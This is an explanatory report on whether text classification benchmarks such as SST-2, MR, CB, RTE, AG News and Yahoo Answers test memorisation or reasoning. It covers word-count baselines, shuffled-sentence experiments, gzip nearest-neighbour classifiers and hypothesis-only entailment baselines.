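# Do classification benchmarks measure memorisation or reasoning? Sentiment, entailment and topic datasets as tests of surface pattern matching

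## What do these tests contain, and what would count as memorising or reasoning?

Text classification means assigning a text to one of a fixed list of categories. Researchers make a benchmark by labelling many texts with the correct category, then count how often the answers of a language model (a program that predicts the next word of a text) match those labels. Sentiment classification separates favourable texts from unfavourable ones. Topic classification sorts texts by subject. In textual entailment, which many papers call natural language inference (NLI), the model labels a pair of texts by whether the first (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) true, makes it false, or does neither.

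In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025) evaluated language models that consult a store of text while they predict. They classed nine datasets of these kinds as "memory-intensive" because they believed a model could solve them "by pattern matching at scale without complex reasoning". They contrasted these with arithmetic, commonsense questions and questions that draw on several documents. Whether the label fits the nine datasets depends on what the test items contain and on what we mean by memory and reasoning.

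### One item of each kind

*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) discusses a film-review sentence which grants that the film drags and repeats itself, "but it has just enough spice to keep it interesting". The correct label is positive, which a reader can work out by noticing that "but" gives the second half of the sentence more weight than the first. Someone who only counted pleasant and unpleasant words would find some of each and have little basis for choosing a label.

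For entailment, Shi, Michael and colleagues (2022), in *kNN-Prompt*, give an example from RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment). The premise is "Time Warner is the world's largest media and Internet company", and the hypothesis is "Time Warner is the world's largest company". The answer is "false", because a larger company may exist in another industry. RTE has only two labels, so "false" covers anything the premise doesn't establish. To answer correctly, a reader must see that removing "media and Internet" widens the claim. Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a model that relied on shared words would answer "true".

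Shi and colleagues also print a headline from AG News, a topic dataset, "Too few games could set back PSP launch - Sony exec". Its label is technology, but GPT-2 large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, classified it as sports. Classifying it correctly requires knowing either that the PSP is a games console or that Sony makes electronics, and hardly any inference. Other topic items have no clear answer. Yahoo Answers, the other topic dataset, includes a question about why an optical mouse does not work on a glass table, and its ten topics include both science and computers. Either is defensible, and inference cannot determine which one is the label.

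### The nine datasets

Shi and colleagues brought the nine datasets together in 2022 to test whether looking things up in a store of text helps a model not trained on the tasks. They described the datasets as diverse. Geng and colleagues introduced the description of them as tests of memory when they reused the set.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Test items | Largest class | What the makers wanted |
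|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film-review sentences, rated by readers | positive, negative | 1,821 | at least 50% | To study how the sentiment of a sentence builds up from its phrases |
| MR | Film-review snippets, with the verdict of the review | positive, negative | 2,000 | about 50% | To train a helper classifier for work on star ratings |
| RT | The same snippets as MR | positive, negative | 1,066 | about 50% | As for MR |
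| CR | Customer reviews | positive, negative | 2,000 | at least 50% | To mine and summarise reviews |
| HYP | News texts | neutral, partisan | 516 | at least 50% | To compare detectors of hyperpartisan news |
| CB | Passages from newspapers, fiction and dialogue | true, false, neither | 56 | 50% | To study when a speaker vouches for an embedded clause |
| RTE | Pairs of short texts | true, false | 277 | at least 50% | To evaluate systems that recognise entailment |
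| AG News | News items | politics, sports, business, technology | unstated | at least 25% | To test networks that read text character by character |
| Yahoo Answers | Users' questions | ten topics | 3,000 | at least 10% | As for AG News |

Geng and colleagues report percentages without test sizes, but most of the sizes can be inferred because each percentage must correspond to a whole number of correct answers. A score of 66.06% on RTE is 183 items out of 277, and 51.79% on CB is 29 out of 56. The table uses the sizes inferred this way. For AG News, too many sizes fit the scores to identify the right one. Where the class counts are missing, the table gives the lowest possible share for the most common label. With ten labels, for instance, that is a tenth of the items.

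The papers that introduced these datasets do not suggest that they were designed to test pattern matching. Socher and colleagues built the treebank behind SST-2 to study composition, or how the meaning of a phrase arises from the meanings of its parts. They ran sentences from film reviews through a parser, a program that breaks a sentence into nested phrases, and collected three people's ratings for each of the resulting 215,154 phrases. The ratings show where in a sentence the sentiment changes, for example at a negation. The team argued that a method that ignores word order cannot handle the hard cases of negation, so they hoped for a dataset on which simple word matching would fall short. SST-2 is the two-label version, which leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total.

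MR began as training data for one component of a method for predicting the star ratings of whole reviews. In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) wanted to know what share of each review's sentences was positive. To avoid labelling sentences by hand, they downloaded 10,662 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects film reviews, and gave each snippet the verdict of the review it came from. They then trained a simple statistical classifier on the snippets and used its output as one input to their rating method.

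CB, the CommitmentBank, comes from linguistics. *The CommitmentBank*, by de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, studies when listeners think a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause the speaker has not asserted. "Jane doesn't know that it is snowing" usually conveys that it is snowing, even though the sentence is a denial. Replacing "know" with "think" largely removes that impression. The dataset contains 1,200 natural passages in which a verb of this kind appears under a negation, a question, an "if" or a word such as "might". At least eight people per passage rated how certain the speaker was of the embedded clause, from +3 (certain that it is true) to −3 (certain that it is false).

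Jiang and de Marneffe (2019), in *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, turned 556 of those passages into entailment items, with the passage as the premise and the embedded clause as the hypothesis. They kept a passage only if at least 80% of its ratings fell in one band: 1 to 3 for entailment, exactly 0 for neutral, or −3 to −1 for contradiction. In one premise, a speaker says that some parents "didn't know the kid was gone"; the hypothesis is "the kid was gone", and the label is entailment. They took CB's hypotheses from the passages because, when annotators write hypotheses to order, the wording tends to give away the label. A negation word, for instance, often signals a contradiction. The 56 items in the table are CB's development set, a small portion usually reserved for tuning.

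For the other datasets, the aims in the table are based mainly on the titles of the papers that introduced them. AG News and Yahoo Answers look closest to plain tests of classification. Geng and colleagues count HYP as a sentiment dataset, although its labels concern political slant and a partisan text can be admiring or hostile.

### Three datasets from one pool of sentences

RT and MR have the same source, although Shi and colleagues credit RT to the 2013 treebank and MR to Pang and Lee. The documentation page for TensorFlow's *rotten_tomatoes* describes RT as 5,331 positive and 5,331 negative sentences first used by Pang and Lee, and the total of 10,662 matches the size of MR. The uploader of Hugging Face's *Movie Review Data*, a public copy of MR, also notes that it seems to be the same data divided differently into training and test parts. Socher and colleagues started from these 10,662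 sentences too, and the treebank has 11,855 because their parser split some of them.

RT and MR therefore split the same pool of sentences differently. If MR's 2,000 test sentences are a random draw, about 200 of RT's 1,066 test sentences (1,066 × 2,000 / 10,662) are in both test sets, and the other 866 or so are in MR's training set. A model trained on MR's training set would then have been trained on most of RT's test sentences and their labels.

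The overlap with SST-2 is a little different because the labels changed along with the split. In MR and RT, each sentence is labelled with the verdict of the whole review, so a lukewarm remark from an admiring review counts as positive. In SST-2, the labels come from people who rated the text on its own, and Socher and colleagues found that readers could take many of the sentences as neutral. Some MR and RT sentences therefore don't contain enough information to determine their labels, and a model that classifies them correctly has either guessed correctly by chance or used information from outside the sentence.

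The suite's nine datasets come from seven sources of text, and three of the datasets use film reviews. A method that happens to suit film reviews will score well on a third of the datasets, and an average over the nine scores gives those reviews three times the weight of the news texts in HYP.

### Accuracy, chance and the largest class

Accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of items, means little unless we know what a model could score without reading the text. The chance level is the average accuracy of uniform guessing, which is 1/k for k labels: 50% on SST-2, 33% on CB and 10% on Yahoo Answers. Geng and colleagues report 59.37% on Yahoo Answers for Llama-2-7B and 59.30% on HYP for Llama-3-8B, two models from Meta working without any store of text. These scores are almost equal, but the Yahoo Answers score is about six times the chance level, while the HYP score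 is about nine points above its chance level of 50%.

The largest-class score is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. It equals the chance level when the classes are the same size and exceeds it otherwise. CB's 56 items are 28 contradictions, 23 entailments and 5 neutral cases, so a program that always answered "false" (contradiction) would score 50%, well above the 33% expected from uniform guessing. Llama-2-7B on its own also scored 50.00% on CB. It may have done more than repeat one label, but the score gives no evidence that it did.

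Accuracy can also hide a failure when classes are uneven. A model that never answered "neither" on CB could still get 51 of 56 items right, or 91%. Jiang and de Marneffe therefore report F1 as well as accuracy. For a single class, F1 combines the share of the model's answers in that class that are right with the share of the class's items that it finds. The average F1 across classes drops sharply when a model ignores one of them.

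Small tests are also noisy. The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 6.7 percentage points at 50% accuracy on the 56 items of CB, and 0.9 points at 84% on SST-2. One CB item changes accuracy by 1.8 points, more than many of the differences researchers discuss.

### What memorising and reasoning could mean

People use "memorisation" for at least three things. A model may recall a test item because its training data contained that item with its answer. It may rely on stored training examples of the same kind, whose labels carry over to the new item. Or it may use a datastore, a body of text that it consults when it makes a prediction and that need not contain any labelled examples. In all three cases, the answer comes from particular stored texts.

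A surface cue is a feature of the wording that lets a model predict the label without making the inference the dataset was built to test. A model may learn such a cue from thousands of examples without memorising any of them. In this report, reasoning means combining several pieces of information to reach an answer not stated in any of them. Geng and colleagues similarly describe reasoning tasks as ones that "require integrating multiple pieces of information to derive new knowledge".

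Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) draw the boundaries differently in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers. They limit memorisation to reproducing a sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) from earlier input almost exactly. They put answers that survive paraphrase and rest on learned associations into a middle category, comprehension. Their example is a multiple-choice question about a man who wants to go where the people are, with "populated areas" among the options. A model can answer it just by associating the two phrases.

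Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as search. A solver starts from an input x, moves through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on, and stops at the first state s_k that meets a condition H(x, s_k) = 1. The choice of each step and the decision to stop must depend on the results of earlier steps, so a procedure that always applies the same three operations in the same order does not count as reasoning.

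They classify contamination, the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data, in the same way. If the training data included the test items, the test measures memorisation. If it included only the benchmark's training examples, the test may still end up measuring no more than comprehension. They give the example of a school mathematics problem, which may require real search from a model trained on three similar problems but little more than habit from one trained on ten thousand.

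Ordinary items in the suite can count as reasoning under one definition and not the other. In the Time Warner item, a solver that combines the premise with the background fact that other industries have large companies is reasoning in the broad sense. By the guide's standard it is probably only comprehending, since the steps are few and don't vary from item to item. Most sentiment and topic items would also count as comprehension, so evidence that a model does no search on these datasets would leave open whether it memorises anything. Geng and colleagues conflate using patterns with memorising when they characterise memory-intensive tasks as those where "utilizing the patterns in the input is sufficient for determining the output". A model could exploit such patterns with no memory of any particular text.

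One weakness of the guide is that Nwadike and colleagues assign items to categories by inspection. They state that a multiple-choice question about a flawed argument for early schooling "cannot be answered through memorization or token-level comprehension alone", but they run no experiment to show it, and the wrong options might well contain cues to the answer. Assigning items this way also conflicts with their main argument, that a correct answer does not reveal which kind of process produced it. If they are right, memorising and reasoning describe what a particular model does with a particular item. We can still say which methods are enough to do well on a dataset, but finding out takes an experiment.

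### One sentence, several routes

Suppose that a test contains the sentence "Not a bad film", with the label positive.

A model whose training data included this sentence and its label can return that label, even if it is wrong. A model that instead trained on "not a bad movie" and "not bad at all", both labelled positive, can label this sentence positive because it resembles them.

A model with a datastore can reach the same answer without any labelled example. Shi and colleagues add "It was" after a review sentence and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" as the next word. Their datastore includes film reviews from IMDB. If it holds passages in which mild praise is followed by "It was" and a favourable word, those passages raise the probability of the positive label.

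Surface cues can produce right or wrong answers. A hypothetical classifier adds up one weight per word: −2 for "bad", −0.5 for "not" and 0 for every other word. It gives a positive sentence containing "not a bad" a total of −2.5 and wrongly labels it negative. Adding a weight of +4 for the phrase "not a bad" raises the total to +1.5, so the classifier now labels the sentence correctly. It still has no general grasp of negation and would need a separate weight for the next such phrase.

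Working out that "not a bad film" is positive takes several steps. "Bad" is unfavourable and "not" denies it, but denying that a film is bad does not amount to calling it good. Socher and colleagues make this point about "not terrible", which means that a film was less bad than a terrible one but leaves open whether it was good. To reach the positive label, a reader must also know that English speakers use "not a bad film" as understated approval, or that the test offers no neutral label and positive fits better than negative. A strictly literal reader would get stuck on this item, which the phrase-counting classifier labels at once.

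All of these methods except the word-by-word count get the same score on the original sentence, but they can give different answers when the sentence changes. For "Not a bad film so much as a pointless one", the phrase-counting classifier gives "pointless" a weight of −1 but still totals +0.5, so it answers positive. A model that had only stored the original sentence has no answer, and the answer of one that relies on similar examples depends on which examples it finds. A reader who follows the whole construction answers negative.

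## How far does counting words get on sentiment and topic?

The classifier that mislabelled "Not a bad film" by adding up word weights is a bag-of-words classifier, which treats a text as a collection of words and ignores their order. It cannot work out what a negation applies to, or which half of a sentence outweighs the other. Its benchmark score therefore roughly indicates how many items a model can answer without doing either.

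### From counts to a label

The simplest method that Wang and Manning (2012) tested in *Baselines and Bigrams* begins by counting, for each word in the training texts, how many positive and how many negative texts contain it. It adds 1 to both counts, so that a word missing from one class doesn't get an infinite weight. The weight of a word w is then

r(w) = ln[(p(w)/P) / (q(w)/Q)],

where p(w) and q(w) are the two adjusted counts, and P and Q are the sums of those counts over all words. To label a new text, the program adds the weights of the words in it, plus a constant that reflects the sizes of the two classes. A total above zero means positive.

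Suppose the classes are the same size and P equals Q, so both drop out. The hypothetical training texts give these weights. Every other word is equally common in both classes, so its weight is 0.

| Word | Positive texts containing it | Negative texts containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| thrilling | 19 | 1 | ln(20/2) = +2.30 |
| performances | 11 | 7 | ln(12/8) = +0.41 |
| dull | 1 | 15 | ln(2/16) = −2.08 |

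"The plot is dull, but the performances are thrilling" totals +0.63, so the classifier labels it positive, as a reader would. "The performances are thrilling, but the plot is dull" also totals +0.63, although most readers would take it as a complaint. Because the two sentences contain the same words, they get the same total whatever the weights are, so the classifier must get one of them wrong.

As with "not a bad", adding a weight for a phrase can fix this case. Only the second sentence contains the pair "thrilling but", and a weight below −0.63 for that pair would correct the label.

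People are not very good at guessing which words indicate sentiment. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, asked two computer science graduate students to list words that would separate good film reviews from bad ones. Counting the words on each student's list gave 58% and 64% accuracy on 1,400 reviews, where chance was 50%. A list of 14 items that the researchers drew up after looking at word frequencies, including those in the test reviews, reached 69%. It included "still" and the question mark, which is common in complaints such as "What was the director thinking?" Three standard methods that learned a weight for each of 16,165 words scored between 80% and 83%.

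### Scores on five of the datasets

In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) assembled the benchmark versions of AG News and Yahoo Answers and trained word-count classifiers on them for comparison. One kind used the 50,000 most frequent words and another the 500,000 most frequent sequences of up to five words. Some versions gave less weight to words that occur in many texts. When there are more than two labels, the classifier gives each word a separate weight for each label and picks the label with the highest total.

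*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, which represents each word as a short list of learned numbers, averages these lists over the text and feeds the result to a linear classifier. The average ignores word order, and the calculation reduces to one weight for each combination of word and label. fastText is therefore still a bag-of-words model, though it can also include word pairs.

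| Dataset | Largest class | Single words | With word sequences | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 25% | 88.8–91.5% | 92.0–92.5% | Zhang and colleagues; Joulin and colleagues |
| Yahoo Answers | 10% | 68.9–72.0% | 68.5–72.3% | Zhang and colleagues; Joulin and colleagues |
| SST-2 | at least 50% | 79.4–81.8% | 83.1% | Socher and colleagues |
| MR | 50% | 76.2–78.1% | 77.7–79.4% | Wang and Manning |
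| CR | 64% | 79.0–80.5% | 80.0–81.8% | Wang and Manning |

These scores were hard to beat at the time. On AG News, counts of word sequences beat every neural network that Zhang and colleagues tried, and on Yahoo Answers their best counting method came within 0.2 points of their best network. On MR, Wang and Manning's best method beat earlier systems that used grammatical structure. Joulin and colleagues doubted that problems as simple as sentiment analysis were the right ones for evaluating deep networks.

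More recent models do better when they are trained on the task. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted language models. An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa reads the whole text at once, and fine-tuning means training it further on labelled examples of the task. On half of the AG News test set, RoBERTa reached an average F1 of 94.6%, which is close to accuracy when the classes are equal in size. GPT-4o from OpenAI scored 87.9% with instructions alone and 89.7% with a few examples in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic scored 91.4% and 90.6% under the same two conditions. Word-sequence counts from 2015 outscored all four of these prompted runs, though both companies have since released stronger models.

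The likely reason is that the word-count classifier learned from 120,000 labelled news items where this dataset draws the line between, say, business and technology, while a prompted model has little more than the names of the labels. Word-count classifiers do much worse with fewer examples. Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, trained one on 100 examples per class and got 78.7% on AG News and 53.3% on Yahoo Answers. With five examples per class, the scores were 41.9% and 23.2%. Users of the nine-dataset suite test language models that have had no training on the tasks, so the amount of training data matters when comparing their scores with those of word-count classifiers. The 59.37% that Geng and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B on Yahoo Answers is far below fastText's 72%, but fastText was trained on 1.4 million labelled questions, together with their best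 answers.

For SST-2, Valdes Gonzalez reports 94.5% accuracy both for BERT and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with examples. That test isn't comparable with the one in the table. Its training, validation and test sets total 67,349 items, but the whole treebank has only 11,855 sentences, so most of the items must be phrases. A random split of phrases will put parts of the same sentence in both the training and the test data, which helps BERT. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) provides a cleaner comparison. Its fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 94.5% on the standard development sentences, about 13 points above the best result from counting single words.

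A word-count classifier gets some items right by luck, so an accuracy of 82% means that it can label fewer than 82% of the items correctly without guessing. If a classifier can label a share k of the items from word counts and gives the most common label to the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c, where c is the share of that label, so k = (a − c)/(1 − c). For the best single-word scores in the table, k is 89% on AG News, 69% on Yahoo Answers, 64% on SST-2 (if its classes are equal), 56% on MR and 46% on CR. Word counts are enough for a large majority of topic items and a smaller majority of film-review sentences, but perhaps for less than half of the customer reviews.

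A high score from counting words shows that a model can get most of a dataset's items right without combining the words into a larger meaning, so correct answers on those items aren't evidence of reasoning. It doesn't show that any particular model skips the reasoning, because a model that worked carefully through every sentence would get those items right too.

### Shuffled sentences

To test whether trained language models use word order, Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on SST-2. For each model, they took equal numbers of positive and negative development sentences that it had classified correctly and shuffled the words in each sentence. Over ten rounds of shuffling, the models still gave the correct label 84.0% of the time. The figure rose to 88.4% when neighbouring words stayed together in pairs and to 90.6% in threes.

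Guessing would have given 50%, so it is more informative to look at the retained share, R, the percentage of above-chance performance that a model keeps after someone damages its input:

R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged input − chance) / (accuracy on intact input − chance).

For shuffled SST-2 sentences, R is 100 × (84.0 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 68%. Pham and colleagues ran the same test on CoLA, a dataset for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Accuracy fell to 50.7%, an R of about 1%, so these models can detect word order when the label depends on it.

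RoBERTa classified 94.5% of the intact sentences correctly and kept the right label on about 84% of those after shuffling, so it labelled about 80% of all sentences correctly both times. That is close to the 79% to 82% that word-count classifiers score on SST-2.

Pham and colleagues also tried to make RoBERTa more attentive to word order. Before fine-tuning it on SST-2, they trained it to detect sentences with two words swapped. Its accuracy on shuffled sentences then fell to 77.0%, so the training had worked, but its accuracy on intact sentences did not improve, averaging 94.2%. The extra training helped slightly on the other tasks in this experiment, including entailment.

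Their claim that a single word could predict the label of at least 60% of the development sentences has weaker support. They took the sentences that RoBERTa classified correctly in all of five shuffles, about 65% of the development set, and looked up the word that contributed most to each answer in a list of positive and negative words. A positive word always went with a positive label, and a negative word went with a negative label 94.4% of the time. But the list contained only about 57% of the words they looked up, so this result directly covers some 37% of the development set. To reach 60%, they appear to have assumed that the missing words predict the label equally well. The method also relies on a trained model to find the right word.

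Readers can often put a short shuffled sentence back together, and "the film thrilling performances are 's" is still recognisable as praise. A model that gives the same answer before and after shuffling may therefore still use word order whenever it is available.

### Looking up similar texts with gzip

*Less is More* (2022) introduced a text classifier with no learned weights. It uses gzip, a file compression program that saves space when strings of characters repeat. If two texts have a lot in common, they compress together into a file not much longer than the file for one of them. The classifier uses this to measure similarity, finds the training texts most similar to the test item and returns their most common label. *Less is More* reports results comparable to those of non-pretrained neural networks on six of seven datasets.

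Opitz found that the gzip classifier's scores in the version published in 2023 were too high. The classifier usually used two neighbours, and when their labels differed, as they often did, the evaluation counted the answer as correct if either label was right. That requires already knowing the correct label. With ties broken at random, gzip's average accuracy over seven datasets, mostly of news, dropped from 82.0% to 73.0%. Measuring similarity by the share of words that two texts have in common gave 74.4%. A classifier trained on word counts reached 87.8%, almost the same as a fine-tuned BERT at 88.1%.

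Opitz left an eighth dataset out of the averages because its training and test texts appeared to be identical, presumably through a loading error. Gzip scored 99.9% there using one neighbour, since the nearest neighbour of each test item was usually the item itself.

A nearest-neighbour classifier literally memorises, because it answers from stored training examples, whereas a trained word count keeps only weights that summarise them all. On the seven datasets, the best nearest-neighbour method averaged 76.5%, about 11 points less than the trained word count. A better measure of similarity might narrow the gap, but these results suggest that topic classification depends most on good word weights, which makes "memory-intensive" a doubtful name for it.

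### The items that word counts get wrong

Counting words fails most clearly on negation. Socher and colleagues negated 21 positive sentences, for example by replacing "most" with "least" in the remark that *Roger Dodger* is "one of the most compelling variations on this theme". A classifier that counted words and word pairs switched from positive to negative for 4 of the 21. A neural network that built up each sentence's sentiment phrase by phrase, following its grammatical structure, switched for 15.

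They also picked out 131 test sentences of the form "X but Y" in which the two parts differ in sentiment. An answer counted as correct only if the labels for X, for Y and for the phrase that joins them were all right. The word-pair classifier was correct on 27% of these sentences and the network on 41%. Such sentences make up only 6% of the full test set, which helps to explain why the network beat the word-pair classifier by just 2.3 points on SST-2 as a whole.

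Other items require less grammar and more knowledge of how people talk. "How could anyone sit through this movie?", an example from Pang and colleagues, contains no obviously negative word, and a reader has to recognise that the question is rhetorical. They also describe reviews in which the writer deliberately raises expectations and then disappoints them. In one, the reviewer praises the plot and actors of a Sylvester Stallone film before adding, "However, it can't hold up". Most of the opinion words in such a review suggest the wrong verdict, so the reader must work out which sentence states the real one.

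On topics, by contrast, Wang and Manning found that adding word pairs made little consistent difference, probably because some keywords indicate the topic on their own. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate "Sony" and "PSP" strongly with technology could correctly label the PSP headline that GPT-2 large misclassified as sports news, without any information about what either word refers to.

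Some of the 13-point gap between word counts and RoBERTa on SST-2 probably comes from sentences with negation or contrast. Some must also come from vocabulary, so the gap is not a measure of reasoning. RoBERTa learned about words from a large body of text before training on labelled reviews, while a word-count model has no information about words missing from its training set.

### Labels that the text does not settle

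No method that relies on the text alone can be expected to reach 100% if some labels are wrong or arbitrary. Suppose a share e of the labels in a two-class test is wrong at random. A perfect reader then scores 1 − e, and a classifier that reads a share a of the texts correctly scores a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With e = 5%, the perfect reader scores 95% and a classifier that reads 82% of the texts correctly scores 78.8%. The label errors lower both scores and narrow the gap between them from 18 points to 16.2.

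Two film review datasets, MR and SST-2, allow a rough comparison because only MR takes its labels from whole reviews. The same kind of word-counting classifier scores 77.9% on MR and 81.8% on SST-2. Noisier labels in MR could explain the difference, but so could the absence of neutral sentences from SST-2, or the labelled phrases on which Socher and colleagues also trained their classifiers.

Accuracy on Yahoo Answers may be close to its ceiling. Joulin and colleagues list scores for very different methods, yet these range only from 68.5% for word sequences to 73.4% for a deep network. The scores would be this close if many questions fit more than one of the ten topics, or if all the methods missed the same kind of evidence. Only having people relabel a sample of the questions could distinguish between these explanations.

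### When the test set shares the shortcut

All the scores in the table come from test items drawn from the same source as the training items, and Haroon (2026) shows in *When Benchmarks Mislead* how misleading such tests can be. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, to detect fake news in Urdu. Fake articles in the training dataset averaged 117 words and real ones 35, so a model could do well by treating long articles as fake. XLM-RoBERTa scored 92.9% on a held-out fifth of the same dataset.

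Haroon then tested the model on a second Urdu dataset, in which fake and real articles were both around 165 words long. The model labelled 99.7% of them as fake, and its accuracy was 50.1%, no better than chance. Haroon reports an F1 of 0.005, which must be a mistake, since answering "fake" almost every time gives an average F1 of about 0.34. A model trained on the second dataset transferred much better, scoring 77.3% on the first dataset and 95.3% on its own held-out articles.

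Length fits this pattern well, but Haroon didn't isolate it as the cause. Cutting every article in the first dataset to 50 words before training only lowered the held-out score from 92.9% to 92.2%. The cut may have left much of the length cue in place, because real articles were usually shorter than 50 words. Differences in subject or style could also have contributed.

Length can hardly be the main explanation in two English datasets. In one, ISOT, fake and real articles are similar in length, yet even a classifier that uses only how often each word appears separates them perfectly. All of ISOT's real articles come from the news agency Reuters, so Haroon suggests that the models learned to recognise the publisher. XLM-RoBERTa scored 100% on ISOT's held-out articles and 50.1% on the other English dataset.

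Sarcasm detection held up better. A model trained on forum posts scored 78.7% on held-out posts and 64.0% on tweets, while a model trained on tweets scored 68.5% on tweets. Sarcastic posts in the forum data are somewhat shorter than the others, and tweets are shorter still. A model that had learned only to call short texts sarcastic would have labelled nearly every tweet sarcastic and scored about 48%.

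A random split cannot reveal a shortcut because the same cue appears in both the training and test data. If long articles are usually fake in the training data, they are usually fake in the test data too, so a model that relies on length still scores well. RoBERTa's 94.6% on AG News may likewise depend partly on wording peculiar to the sources in that collection. To find out, researchers would need articles from other sources, or test items edited so that the cue no longer predicts the correct label.

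## How much of textual entailment can be answered from surface cues?

In 2018, two groups of researchers trained classifiers on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a large entailment dataset. The classifiers chose the right one of three labels for about two thirds of the test items. This is surprising because word counts should be of little use when the label depends on how two texts relate. Nothing in the sentence "The pets are sitting on a couch", for example, shows whether it is true of a premise that the classifier has not seen. The nine-dataset suite uses CB and RTE rather than SNLI or its successor MultiNLI. CB and RTE have a different history, so the findings about SNLI may not apply to them.

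### Hypotheses written to order

SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) contains about 570,000 sentence pairs, and its premises are captions of Flickr photographs. For each caption, a crowd worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. MultiNLI (MNLI) follows the same procedure with more varied premises, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations.

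*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives three sentences that crowd workers wrote for the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed sentence replaces the woman and the men with "at least three people". The neutral one adds a motive, "to help provide for her family", and the contradictory one says that she is not taking money for her sticks. These are quick ways to write the required sentences, and they produce recognisable patterns in the wording. Vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggest entailment, purposes and causes suggest the neutral label, and negations suggest contradiction. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors".

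Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, measured how well a word w predicts a label l by counting the hypotheses that contain it:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w).

Of the hypotheses containing "Nobody", 99.7% are labelled contradiction in SNLI's training set and 77.1% in MultiNLI's. Most of SNLI's captions describe somebody doing something, so a hypothesis such as "Nobody is sleeping" will usually contradict its caption. A classifier can therefore answer "contradiction" whenever it finds the word. It would be wrong if the premise were "The street is empty" and the hypothesis "Nobody is in the street", which is an entailment, but a worker looking at photo captions would rarely write such a pair.

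### Scores without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, the word-averaging classifier from the topic experiments, on only the hypotheses and their labels. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where the largest class makes up 34.3% of examples, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, where the largest class makes up about 35%.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment on ten datasets with a neural network that processes the words in order. The last column of the table corrects for lucky guesses the same way the word-count estimates for sentiment and topic do.

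| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Largest class | Hypothesis only | Answerable without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 34.3% | 69.0% | 53% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 35.5% | 55.5% | 31% |
| SPR | Templates | 65.4% | 86.6% | 61% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 60.0% | 66.6% | 16% |
| JOCI | Programs that generate likely consequences | 57.3% | 62.6% | 13% |
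| FN+ | Premises with one word replaced | 57.5% | 61.1% | 9% |
| SICK | Rules that rewrite sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0% |
| DPR | Premises with the pronoun filled in | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0% |

Gururangan and colleagues write that artefacts are enough to correctly classify two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MultiNLI. After allowing for lucky guesses, the shares are closer to half of SNLI and a third of MultiNLI.

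A model can also score well without the premise by using legitimate knowledge of the world. SPR's hypotheses assert things like "Experts were sentient", and the network had learned that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, so it did not need the premise. In FN+, however, a program made the false hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words, which produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". When Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly rejected, only 20% were grammatical.

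### Whether models that see the premise ignore it

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis shows how well a dataset's labels can be predicted without the premise. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that popular entailment datasets "permitted models to rely on shortcut heuristics". "Permitted" is accurate because a model that receives both texts might still use the premise, as Srikanth and Rudinger argued in 2022.

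Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" items, which their hypothesis-only fastText classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. DIIN, an entailment model that saw both texts, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But DIIN must have used the premise on a great many of the hard items, because a model that used only the hypothesis, and used it in the same way as fastText, would have got them all wrong.

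Liu and colleagues built a stricter version. They collected words and short patterns that strongly predict a label, and called an item hard only if every such pattern in its hypothesis pointed to a wrong label. InferSent, a network from 2017, scored 58.9% on the hard SNLI items and 97.2% on the easy ones. RoBERTa, trained on far more text, scored 75.8% and 98.9%. Both models therefore answered most hard items correctly despite the cues, but their lower scores on these items suggest that the cues still influenced them.

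Some of the gap may come from bad labels, because mislabelled items are more likely to end up in the hard set. Liu and colleagues print a hard item that pairs a "bare-chested man" in the premise with a gentleman who has "no chest hair" in the hypothesis. The official label is entailment, but a bare chest can be hairy, so a careful reader would choose neutral and be marked wrong.

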